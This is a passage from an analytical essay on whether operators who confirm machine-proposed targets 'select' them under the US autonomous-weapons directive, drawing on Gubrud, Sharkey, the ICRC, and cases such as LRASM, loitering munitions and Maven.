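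Legal review is a limited check on how operators confirm targets. According to the 2017 US paper on autonomy, reviewers generally ask whether a weapon would be illegal in all circumstances. They need the facts of a particular operation to settle most questions about targeting. A drone whose operators approve cues too quickly would pass such a review if other operators could use it lawfully.

The duty to allow human judgment bears most directly on the operator's tap. In an August 2018 paper, the United States distinguished judgment from control. It said an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment" by "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". The official position therefore doesn't treat every button press as an exercise of judgment, and a weapon whose design encourages reflexive approval could breach the directive.

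The breach wouldn't change the weapon's classification, because the proviso refers to control. It might also go unnoticed. In a senior review, top officials verify that the interface and training allow appropriate judgment, but for a semi-autonomous weapon, the service that wants the weapon certifies the operators' training itself. The Pentagon's operational test office does, however, evaluate the testing of programs under its oversight.

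The directive sets no minimum time or information for a confirmation and doesn't specify what share of cues a unit should reject before its confirmations count as selection. The United States has defended this flexibility on principle, saying in its August 2018 paper that "appropriate" can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Meier had argued in 2016 that the relationship between people and machines extends through a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to engage. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that reports on UN meetings, noted that the US delegation rejected any "one size fits all" standard and left unclear how much judgment it thought an individual attack required.

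There are good reasons not to write fixed numbers into the definition. Ten seconds may be too long for a crew under missile attack and far too short for an operator watching a parked truck. A required rejection rate would be worse. If half of a detector's cues are false, as on the road with 200 trucks, an operator who approves 98 percent of them is plainly not checking, but if only 1 percent are false, a careful operator might approve 99 percent. The approval rate is informative only if someone knows how many cues were wrong. Testers could find out by mixing in decoys, but the directive doesn't specifically require it.

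A minimum for information would be easier to defend, and the defenders have come close to proposing one. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) list three components of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, they have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, and they have a tested weapon and proper training. The directive covers testing and training at length, but its treatment of the operator's information consists mostly of the word "appropriate" and a rule that interfaces should support "informed and appropriate decisions". Under the directive, the under secretary for research also oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons, so the department isn't opposed to minimums, but it has not asked for one for the operator's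 decision.

### A line that outlasts the technology

The directive's categories depend on the operator's role, which defenders argue makes them durable. In its 2017 paper on characteristics, the United States argued that a technical definition would become obsolete and would focus attention on the machine, whereas the law concerns how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. It compared asking which algorithm a weapon uses to asking whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, which is irrelevant under the law of war. The United States quoted this passage in a 2024 submission to the UN. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, also favored looking at the human role because "technology changes".

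In a CSIS commentary, Allen argues that a hypersonic missile that uses machine learning to improve its flight path is no closer to being autonomous under the directive, because that software doesn't select or engage targets. Scharre and Horowitz similarly argue that a weapon can get much better at recognizing targets and remain semi-autonomous if it attacks only what a person has decided to attack.

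The directive's definitions do not depend on a particular kind of software, and they have held up so far. They were issued in 2012, just as deep learning was taking off, and the 2023 revision kept their core. Definitions based on the software of 2012 would probably have needed replacing within a few years. The department has instead dealt with new technology mainly through the directive's general duties, by adding rules on testing AI and on making it understandable to its users.

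But a definition can last because it ignores something important. Suppose an early version of a drone's software marks every warm object on a road, and the operator has to work out which ones are tanks. After several updates, the software labels the tanks, ranks them and proposes one, and the operator only has to agree. The updates need further testing, but the drone remains semi-autonomous, even though the operator now contributes much less to the choice of target. Scharre and Horowitz suggested "human-targeted" as a clearer name for semi-autonomous weapons. That name easily fits the early version, but whether it fits the later one depends on what the operator does before agreeing.

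## The critics' case that confirming is not selecting

Critics of the semi-autonomous category make three complaints that bear on cueing, and often combine them. Some object to the word "selected", because an operator who confirms a machine's proposal seems to have approved a target without selecting one. Others object to the words "intended to", which classify a weapon by what the military plans to do with it rather than by what it can do. Many expect operators who confirm targets all day to stop checking them. These complaints need separate answers, because better training might keep operators checking but would not resolve either objection to the wording.

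### The argument in five steps

No critic seems to have published the complaint about "selected" as a complete argument. Its parts are scattered across several works, and they fit together like this:

1. To select a target is to pick it out from what is there.
2. In a weapon that cues, the detector picks the target out.
3. The operator only accepts or declines what the detector has picked out.
4. Accepting or declining something is not picking it out.
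5. So the machine selects the target, and the operator authorizes the attack.

If the argument is sound, a weapon that asks for confirmation isn't semi-autonomous under the directive, although it isn't autonomous either.

Step 1 stays close to the dictionary meaning of "select". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) starts from the word's ordinary sense, which is to choose something in preference to others. Sari is an international lawyer who isn't attacking the directive, and other parts of his paper support its defenders.

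Step 2 appears in campaigners' vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), defined "human-in-the-loop weapons" as robots that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". Under this definition the robot selects and the person gives the order, as in step 5. But Human Rights Watch put these robots in a separate category from those that attack without human input, so it can't be cited for the view that human-in-the-loop weapons are autonomous.

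Gubrud comes closest to step 3. Step 4 carries most of the weight, and critics have argued for it least.

### What Gubrud asked

Gubrud raised the problem within a year of the directive's first version. In *US killer robot policy* (2013), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he reviewed the functions that the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon perform and noted that it doesn't specify what the operator must do to select a target. He asked whether a spoken "OK", a gesture, or a signal from a neural interface would be enough. He called the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "fuzzy and broken" and expected advancing technology to cross it as a matter of course.

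Gubrud (2015) returned to the question in the same journal, writing that selection might mean a commander's decision, an operator's commands to the weapon, or "The system telling a human it's detected some targets, and getting a 'Go'". He thought the 2012 definition of target selection left a great deal unexplained. He also asked whether answers about what counts as selection would grow more permissive as the technology improved.

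Gubrud was asking questions, not asserting that a "Go" can never be a selection. He described weapons that need only a "Go" as "nearly autonomous" and wrote that human control isn't meaningful if operators "just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability". His proposed rule for such weapons would require an accountable operator to act deliberately whenever there was a choice between possible targets, and require the weapon to keep an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. That rule would be pointless if an operator could never select from what a machine had found.

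Gubrud's best support for step 2 is his argument that machines make decisions. Scharre and Horowitz prefer not to use the word "decision" for anything a weapon does. Gubrud replied that, for an engineer, machines plainly make decisions. A missile approaching an unknown ship computes a score for how well the ship matches its database and compares the score with a threshold. The designers can't set the threshold at certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything.

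The drone's detector works the same way. If a fourth vehicle on the road scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, the software draws no box around it. A person chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier, but only the software applied it to this vehicle. If the operator is watching the boxes and not the whole picture, nobody will consider the vehicle.

Gubrud's main objection is much broader than the tap. He would call any system autonomous while it operates without further human intervention, an approach he named "autonomy without mystery". By that test, the drone in the three-vehicle example becomes autonomous when jamming cuts its link, even if the operator chose the vehicle carefully. If the tapped vehicle passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the software must decide whether it is the same vehicle, and Gubrud would want a person to make that decision.

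He accepted that many existing homing missiles are autonomous by this test, and he proposed listing the kinds of weapon that a treaty would exempt. He also endorsed his colleague Heather Roff's remark that autonomous versus semi-autonomous weapons is "a distinction without a difference". These points do not support step 4, because they do not depend on how the operator chose the target and would apply equally to an operator who had found the vehicle with binoculars.

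### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made a distinction that the directive doesn't make. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines, and his book chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) gave a fuller analysis. The table below lists the levels in his wording, with the directive's category for each.

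| Level | Division of labor | Sharkey's verdict | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | Ideal | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if the operator steers the munition by hand |
| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | Could be acceptable, if the human deliberates | Semi-autonomous |
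| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | Unacceptable | Semi-autonomous, on the more natural reading of the 2023 text |
| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | Unacceptable | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Unacceptable | Autonomous |

The directive groups levels 2 and 3 together because both require a person to act before an attack, but Sharkey would accept nothing above level 2. In his wording, the program "provides a list" at level 2 and "selects" at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded the scale slightly but kept the contrast. In their version, the program "suggests alternative targets" at level 2 and "selects targets" at level 3.

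That wording makes it look as if the five-step argument is Sharkey's, but he gives a different reason for rejecting level 3. He cites an experiment in which people using an interface for supervising missiles in flight became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He concludes that people shown a single solution tend to trust it and don't look for evidence against it. This argument is about how well people check, so someone who disagreed with him about the meaning of "select" could still accept it.

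He also doesn't think a list solves the problem. He calls a ranked list "particularly problematic" because operators may take whatever is at the top unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. Three boxes marked 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62 are such a list. An operator who always taps the highest number is formally at level 2 but behaves as though at level 3.

One difficulty with using the scale to classify weapons is that the same drone can move between levels during a flight. If there are three vehicles on the road, it offers the operator a list. If two of them turn off behind some trees, it offers a single target, which the operator can only accept or reject. The detector runs the same computation in both cases, so it would be odd to say that it began selecting targets when the two vehicles disappeared. The Pentagon has to classify a weapon before anyone builds it, when it can't know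 how many vehicles will be on the road.

A reviewer can, however, tell from the specification what the display will show. If a system finds three vehicles but is designed to present only the highest-scoring one, its designers have chosen level 3. The drafters could have treated that design differently from one that shows all three, but neither text makes this distinction.

Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control include the ability to react to changes after planning the attack and a means of aborting it quickly. Even a careful choice among three boxes wouldn't meet them if jamming then cut the link to the drone, because nobody could call it back. DiNapoli thinks a requirement of this kind is too strict, partly because states already use weapons that don't meet it.

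### The Red Cross and the meaning of "select"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, focused on what it calls the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Weapons also automate functions such as navigation and communications, most of which raise no special concern. The ICRC's approach has been influential, although Hayir observes in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* that no way of defining these weapons has won every state's approval.

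How much the approach helps the critics depends on what "selecting" includes, and the ICRC has changed its definition. According to Sari, in 2014 it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate functions. On that list, the operator can still do the selecting after the drone's detector has found and followed the vehicles. In 2015 the ICRC redefined "select" to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Under this wider definition, the detector has done most of the selecting before anyone looks at the screen, and step 2 is true almost by definition.

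The ICRC does not necessarily regard a confirmed cue as an autonomous attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. After someone activates such a weapon, sensor data that match a general target profile trigger the use of force, whereas in the three-vehicle example a tap triggers it. The paper adds that "locking on" to predefined targets doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it excludes tools that merely support human decisions from its scope. It also insists that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine, so a thoughtless tap would still trouble the ICRC.

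Governments at the UN talks have also argued over the word "select". The current draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator, and a weapon must do all three to qualify. Sari reports the worry that if selecting means only the final approval, a weapon falls outside the definition as long as one person rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. He considers the worry valid and proposes reading "select" broadly enough to include identification, then asking which parts of the work people do and which the machine does.

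The draft also has an exclusion that resembles the directive's semi-autonomous category. In March 2026 it covered cases in which whoever is responsible for an attack "chooses" the specific target. By June the verb was "determines", which is close to the "determination" that the Pentagon removed from its own definition in 2023. The verb matters most when the operator is shown only one box, because an operator who presses "yes" has determined what the drone will attack but has chosen it only in the sense of preferring an attack to no attack.

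### Three boxes, then one

The best reply to the five-step argument is to accept that the detector picks vehicles out but reject step 4. The machine's proposals have no effect until the operator acts, and if the operator refuses them all, nothing happens to any of the vehicles. Someone with that power decides what the drone attacks, even if a machine produced the shortlist. The 2012 text directly supports this reply because it defined selection as a "determination", and that definition overrides the ordinary meaning of the word. The 2023 change to "identification" weakens this support.

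Military practice also supports the reply. Sari describes how NATO plans attacks. Political leaders approve kinds of target, staffs find and nominate particular ones, reviewers check that they are lawful, and a commander approves a prioritized list. Before firing, the crew confirms that what it sees is the approved target. NATO calls the whole process selecting targets, yet hardly anyone in it picks out a target unaided. Step 4 implies that a commander who approves a staff's nominations can't be selecting targets. Critics can answer that the staff are people, so a person selected the target at some stage, whereas a drone's operator may be the only person who ever considers that particular vehicle. This is a fair answer, but it is a reason to ask more of the operator and doesn't show that accepting a proposal can't be selecting.

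With three boxes on the screen, the argument fails at step 3, because the operator picks one vehicle and leaves two, and can pick the one marked 0.62, rather than merely accepting or declining. The law of war uses "select" in this way. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives of similar value to select the one that puts civilians in least danger. Sari notes that the rule assumes someone has already identified the objectives.

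The critics are still right on a smaller point, that the operator chose from a set the software had narrowed. How much this matters depends on the display. If the operator can tap any vehicle in the video, with or without a box, the boxes are only suggestions. If the screen responds only to taps inside a box, the operator could not have chosen the fourth vehicle, at 0.48. In both cases, the operator selected the vehicle that the drone attacked.

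With one box, step 3 is true and the argument depends on step 4. Sari's account of the ordinary meaning helps the defenders, because he says selecting requires alternative candidates or alternative courses of action. An operator with one vehicle on the screen has no other candidate but does have another course of action, holding fire. Sari adds that if selecting is separate from identifying, it can only be the act of committing to one course over others. The operator makes that commitment by pressing "yes."

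Critics can cite a 2019 judgment, quoted by Sari, in which the International Criminal Court described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Sari takes this to show that selecting is a kind of decision. But the court named selecting and deciding separately, and an operator who approves a single box has more clearly decided on the attack than selected the target.

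An operator who sees the boxes one at a time can lose much of the choice between targets. Suppose all three vehicles are on the road, but the display shows only the one with the highest score and moves to the next after a refusal. If the operator would approve any of the three 80 percent of the time, regardless of earlier refusals, the drone attacks the top-ranked vehicle in 80 percent of cases, the second in 16 percent (0.2 × 0.8) and the third in about 3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). In just under 1 percent of cases it attacks nothing. If the software reverses the order, the drone attacks the lowest-scoring vehicle in 80 percent of cases.

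This operator is equally willing to attack all three vehicles, so the software's ordering determines which one the drone will probably hit, and the operator decides only whether to hit it. If the software showed all three boxes at once, the operator would decide both. Showing one vehicle at a time also makes the comparison in Additional Protocol I harder, because an operator who approves the first vehicle never learns that the second was farther from the houses.

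The claim that the operator selected the target is clearly true when the software shows three boxes. When it shows one, the claim is true if selecting a target means determining that it is to be attacked, as it did in the directive's 2012 text, but doubtful if it means picking the target out. The claim is more convincing when refusal is a practical option. If the drone keeps searching after a "no", the operator can wait for a better target, but if a "no" ends the mission and wastes the drone, the operator is under pressure to accept what the software offers.

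Gubrud objected to any definition that relies on the human decision alone. He wrote that if a person only has to nominate the target, even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might count as semi-autonomous. He is right that the label indicates little about how capable or dangerous a weapon is. Its narrower purpose in the directive is to mark the weapons whose targets a person has decided on.

### Planned use and actual capability

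The objection to "intended to" would remain even if everyone agreed that confirming is selecting. A weapon that can find, track and rank vehicles may not be intended to work without an operator, but Gubrud argued in a 2013 article that "at most it would require a trivial modification to do so", and perhaps only a hack. He wrote that at least three companies were already selling such systems. Changing the line of code that makes the drone wait for approval would turn it from an exempt weapon into the kind that senior review was meant for.

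Later reporting makes the objection less hypothetical. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, operators usually approve attacks by loitering munitions, but some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval. It cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used munitions that attack without approval in the last stage of flight. The directive doesn't bind Ukraine, but the reports suggest that an army under pressure could easily drop the approval step.

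It is hard to decide what a test of capability should cover. Almost any armed drone with a camera and an autopilot could attack by itself if someone added the right software. A test that covers what a weapon could do after an engineer worked on it for a week would include most of these drones, even those whose makers never wrote an autonomous mode. If the test covers only what the weapon can do as delivered, a manufacturer can pass by leaving one function switched off.

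In a procurement program, requirements, test plans and training manuals provide evidence of intention, though intention may sound vaguer. The directive's rules on weapons with an autonomous mode and on modifications in the field also cover some of the cases that worried Gubrud. The directive requires safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms to address hacking, but Gubrud doubted that any amount of analysis or field testing could find every flaw in such complex software.

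This reply is more convincing inside the Pentagon than outside it, because the department can find out what its own weapons are intended to do. A foreign government can't, and it learns little from being told that a drone isn't meant to find and attack targets on its own if the drone is able to. Gubrud was writing about arms control, where governments have to worry about what a rival's weapons could do. His objection is therefore strong against copying "intended to" into a treaty, but weaker against using it to decide who must approve a weapon.

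The argument has some force even there, because intentions can change faster than hardware. Gubrud expected that in desperate combat the military would turn autonomy up to its highest level. Officials would then have to approve the change during a war, for a weapon already in the field. Weapons are reviewed before development, however, so that officials can raise doubts while the design can still change.

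### When approval becomes routine

The practical objection has the most supporters, several of whom do not dispute the directive's definitions. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automated features in 28 air defense systems and examined failures involving four systems that brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more of the work. Control had become "meaningless" in two senses: the task was too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and each new automated function left them less to control.

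They wrote about human control in general and didn't argue that a person who confirms a target has failed to select it. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts even recommended that Britain align its definition of autonomous weapons with those of partners such as the United States.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a similar complaint about newer software. It argues that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping. ARI wants Congress to require, with exceptions, at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. But the paper mainly criticizes arrangements in which the operator can only veto, and ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default. ARI therefore sees requiring a person to approve each attack as part of the remedy,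 as long as that person has time to think.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, criticizes the phrase "human in the loop", which the directive doesn't use. He argues that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human contributes, so it covers both an operator who understands the situation and one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. His example is C-RAM, an Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some writers consider the person out of the loop. The proviso also sets no minimum for what the operator contributes.

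One reply is that an operator who approves a target carelessly has still made a decision. A judge who signs every warrant without reading it has still issued those warrants, and the remedy is to discipline the judge. Classifying weapons by how attentive their operators are would also be unworkable, because the same drone could be semi-autonomous on one shift but not on the next. On this view, careless approval should be addressed through the directive's rules on judgment, training and interfaces, which apply however the weapon is classified.

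This reply answers the complaint about careless individuals, but it is weaker when the design itself makes checking impossible. If a display shows one box for two seconds to someone watching six drones, the department can predict without observing any operators that they will approve without looking. It can know this before it buys the weapon, just as it can know whether the weapon has an autonomous mode. The reply then depends on reviewers enforcing the requirement of "appropriate" judgment, which is undefined.

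Bode and Watts argue that decades of operating air defense systems have created an unspoken norm, in which militaries accept a reduced role for the operator because that is how existing systems work. An undefined standard can drift in the same way. If most crews come to approve cues in two seconds, two seconds may begin to look appropriate, and each new weapon will seem no worse than the last.

They propose three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice. Under DiNapoli's looser test, control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. This test concerns what a person can do, so an operator who could check a cue but doesn't would seem to pass.

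Both proposals give the defenders a better reply than simply pointing out that the operator tapped to confirm. An operator with one box on the screen may know that the detector confuses farm machinery with armor, may be able to zoom out and see what is beside the vehicle, and may be free to refuse without losing the drone. That operator can understand and influence what happens, and it would be strange to deny that they selected the target merely because the software found it. An operator who has only the box, the label and a few seconds of cropped video can still stop the attack, but has almost no basis for refusing.

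## Weapons and software at the edge of the category

Few real weapons match the example of the drone and the three vehicles. Four questions help to classify them: what did the machine propose, what did the operator choose, what could the weapon still change after that choice, and which category applies under the directive's wording? Makers rarely publish full details of what the operator chooses or what the weapon can change afterwards, so some of the classifications below depend on press accounts or sales language.

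### A missile with two labels

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a stealthy cruise missile that Lockheed Martin builds to attack well-defended ships. The Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR) says in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the missile has "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that can use "less-precise target cueing data" to pinpoint specific targets. People and distant sensors cue the missile by giving it the target's rough location, whereas a drone cues its operator. The missile then finds the target without proposing it to anyone.

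Al Defaiya's *Lockheed Martin Conducts Second LRASM Flight Test* (2013) reports that a B-1B bomber released the missile, which flew through its planned waypoints while a data link sent it targeting updates. The missile then switched to "autonomous guidance", identified the moving target with its own sensors and hit it.

Sources differ on whether to call the missile autonomous or semi-autonomous. Army Recognition's *LRASM* has almost the same sentence as the Navy, but with "autonomous" in place of "semi-autonomous". The Army Recognition page is undated, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone relabeled the missile, though the wording of the 2013 test report suggests that "autonomous" came first. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM* applies "semi-autonomously" to the missile's navigation, and Shephard Media's *BAE begins production on LRASM sensors* applies it to detecting and identifying ships. Neither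 use matches the directive's, under which a missile can navigate and recognize ships entirely by itself and still be semi-autonomous, provided that its crew selected the target.

The classification therefore depends on what the crew chose. According to Shephard Media, the sensor can seek specific high-threat targets within a group of ships. Suppose the group has one aircraft carrier and four identical destroyers. If the crew wants the carrier, a seeker that can tell a carrier from a destroyer will find the right ship, because only one fits. If the crew wants one particular destroyer, the same seeker may be unable to tell it from the other three. The crew could instead select all five ships, since under the 2023 text a particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, and the missile could then hit any of them and remain semi-autonomous. The missile would be autonomous if the crew ordered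 it to sink any destroyer of that class, wherever it found one.

The Pentagon has apparently treated LRASM as semi-autonomous. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and LRASM was presumably far enough along by then to have needed one if officials had considered it autonomous. This evidence is indirect, because a waiver would also explain the lack of a review, as Breaking Defense points out. Gubrud's broader test would classify LRASM as autonomous once the updates stop, but it would classify most homing missiles the same way.

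The semi-autonomous label will be harder to defend as the missile's range grows. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives a range of about 1,600 kilometers for the new C-3 version, against 320 to 480 for the C-1. At an assumed 900 kilometers an hour, a C-1 would take 32 minutes to fly 480 kilometers, while a ship moving at 20 knots could travel about 20 kilometers. The C-3 would take about 107 minutes to reach its full range, and the ship could travel 66 kilometers. Without updates on the ship's position, the area that might contain it would be about eleven times larger for the C-3 and more likely to include other ships.

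The C-3 can exchange information with satellites, which should shrink that area. It also uses AI for "target discrimination", so whenever satellite updates fail, more will depend on the missile's software correctly identifying the ship the crew selected. The directive's clause on homing missiles relies on tactics to keep other ships out of the seeker's view and doesn't mention software that picks out the right ship when others are in view.

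### Drones that wait for an operator

Loitering munitions are closer to the cueing drone, because they can search before anyone has chosen a target. The descriptions of the Switchblade, the Altius and the June 2025 raid in this table come from Just Security.

| Weapon | What the machine proposes | What the operator chooses | What the weapon can still change | Category under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
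| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Little, because the operator largely pilots it | One target, before the final dive | Its path toward that target | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700, as reportedly used | A potential target that it has identified | Whether to engage or abort | Not publicly clear | Semi-autonomous, unless it also has a mode meant to attack without approval |
| Ukrainian drones in the June 2025 raid | Targets that onboard vision identifies and ranks | The final targets or target groups, on a screen | Its path, and perhaps the aircraft it hits within a group | Semi-autonomous, if it can't leave the chosen group |
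| Harpy, in autonomous mode | Nothing | An area and the types of radar to attack | Which radar it attacks | Autonomous |

The Switchblade is the easiest case. If the operator steered it all the way to impact, it might fall outside the directive as a manually guided munition, but it can pursue a chosen target without a data link, so the directive covers it. The operator both finds and chooses the target, so even the critics' five-step argument doesn't apply.

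The Altius is harder to classify because its maker, the American company Anduril, has described it in two ways. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an "operator on the loop", which suggests that it can attack unless the operator stops it. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The Altius would need senior review for attacks on enemy ground forces if the Pentagon bought it with a mode that matched the marketing, but it would be exempt if it had only the mode the chief executive described.

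Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the military's choice to let it act alone. This fits the directive, which classifies weapons by intended function, but it doesn't make a brochure authoritative. The article warns that contractors will use whatever terms win contracts. The specification is better evidence. If the software cannot start an attack without a command, the approval step is part of the weapon. If only the manual requires an operator to approve each attack, a unit can drop that step without modifying the drone, although the directive requires a commander to get specific approval before doing so.

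Sometimes nobody outside the unit involved knows which mode the unit used. A 2021 UN report described possible attacks in Libya by Turkish Kargu-2 drones on convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. An operator may have chosen the targets before the connection ended, so the lack of a connection doesn't show whether the drone was fully autonomous.

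### Finishing an attack without a link

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, the targets were aircraft on the ground. An operator's choice of a parked aircraft stays valid for longer than a choice of a moving vehicle, which can pass out of sight and be confused with another. If a drone loses its signal, it can fly to where the operator saw the aircraft and probably find it there.

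Just Security reports that the drones could identify and prioritize targets through onboard vision, but does not make clear whether they could attack targets outside a group the operator had selected. If an operator chose a row of five bombers and the drone picked the nearest, it hit a member of a selected group. If it could have moved on to aircraft in another row after the signal failed, it would have had an autonomous mode under the directive's definitions. An American program office copying the design would have to establish which of these the software allowed.

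*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post that draws on press reports, describes a Ukrainian drone swarm near Chasiv Yar that reportedly cut its communications in mid-2024 and chose and struck targets without human input. The account is unconfirmed, and Kyiv denies fielding such systems. If it is accurate, the swarm was autonomous, because the drones found the targets after the last human decision. In the airfield raid, by contrast, the operators had chosen their targets before any drone had to continue alone.

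The Harpy's makers designed it to find radars without an operator's help, not only when a communications link is lost. Sari lists it alongside the Phalanx, an automated gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980. Both would be autonomous under the directive, but the Phalanx is exempt from senior review when a crew supervises it in defense of its own ship. No such exemption covers a Harpy hunting for radars over enemy territory. If a crew launched a Harpy at a single radar whose position it knew, in an area with no others, an operator would have selected the target, and the attack would closely resemble firing a homing missile. The Harpy would still count as autonomous for senior review, because any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes does.

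### The formation that scatters

Noah Tan's July 2026 article in Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters. This case falls between the airfield raid and the Harpy. A commander chose the formation before launch without any proposal from the machines, but the swarm can still select which tanks to attack and must also determine which ones belonged to the formation.

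For example, suppose the formation has ten tanks moving at 30 kilometers an hour. In 20 minutes they can cover 10 kilometers, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. If another unit has five tanks of the same model inside that circle, and the swarm is equally likely to find any of the fifteen, then on average one in three of the tanks it finds will be one that nobody selected. All fifteen may be lawful targets, in which case the only error would be in selection.

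The defenders' best argument is based on the clause on homing missiles, which doesn't require certainty even though a target ship moves while the missile is in flight. If the tanks have gone only as far as the nearest wood, and reconnaissance shows no others nearby, a swarm searching that wood works much like the missile.

The comparison gets weaker as the search widens, because a swarm that keeps enlarging its search until it finds a tank is more likely to detect other units' tanks. The 2023 text's limits on the time and area of an engagement also count against a wide search, since a commander's approval of an attack on a column on a road hardly covers a search of 314 square kilometers.

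Sari's work on the law of war supports a similar conclusion. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He argues that this duty applies to the actual object under attack and continues until a person or machine has identified it. By his account, the ICRC holds that the operator must fully discharge the duty before launching the weapon. On Sari's view, the commander's check of the formation can't complete the verification of a tank that the swarm finds behind a barn 20 minutes later. But he also considers how operators and machines might divide the work of verification, so his argument doesn't by itself require a person to approve each tank.

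The commander's choice still covers any tank that a sensor has kept in view since the decision. But a swarm designed to work out for itself which tanks across a wide area had been in the formation should count as having an autonomous mode.

Just Security also notes that if the swarm attacks unlawfully after the formation breaks up, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The US position is that people remain responsible for attacks, but it doesn't specify which person, or for which decision.

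### Maven and software that isn't a weapon

Maven Smart System, the software that proposes the most targets, is used by military staffs rather than carried on a drone. Made by the American company Palantir, it grew out of a Pentagon project to analyze drone video and now combines many sources of data on a digital map. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every combatant command was using it by March 2026. The deputy secretary of defense wrote in a memo that the department would make it a program of record, a status that brings stable funding.

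GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven. More than 179 data feeds flow into the system, which could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 a day afterward. These models, which include Anthropic's Claude, are useful at headquarters, though they may have no clear use on board a weapon.

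US forces used AI tools heavily against Iran in 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported, citing Central Command, that the tools helped manage enormous amounts of data. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about a week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. These numbers don't show how many targets Maven proposed, since planners may have prepared many of them long before. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that public discussion has misunderstood AI's role in the strikes. Facts are also scarce, and in an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, host Jon Bateman complained that the government won't explain what the main systems do.

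The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Wondrasek writes that the investigation has put Maven under scrutiny, but that is not evidence that the software proposed the school as a target.

Maven on its own appears to fall under the 2023 directive's exclusion for systems that aren't weapon systems, so it would fit neither the autonomous nor the semi-autonomous category. Suppose Maven marks a building as a likely missile depot. An officer accepts the proposal, a commander approves the strike, and a ship's crew loads the coordinates into a cruise missile. The missile is semi-autonomous at most, because people chose the target and the missile can change little except its route.

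As a result, the directive's duties are misplaced in this strike. The department must test the missile realistically and give its crew a display they can understand. The directive doesn't require the same for the software that found the building or the screen on which the officer accepted it as a target. The officer runs neither a platform nor a weapon, so the ship's crew fits the directive's definition of an operator better. Under a literal reading of that definition, the crew "selects" a target it may know only as coordinates, while the officer who examined Maven's proposal isn't an operator.

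Sari draws a sensible legal distinction between weapons and decision-support software, which informs a decision to use force but doesn't apply force itself. He also observes that a headquarters has far more processing capacity than a weapon can carry. The gap in the directive's coverage matters because the software with the most capacity to propose targets is therefore likely to fall within it.

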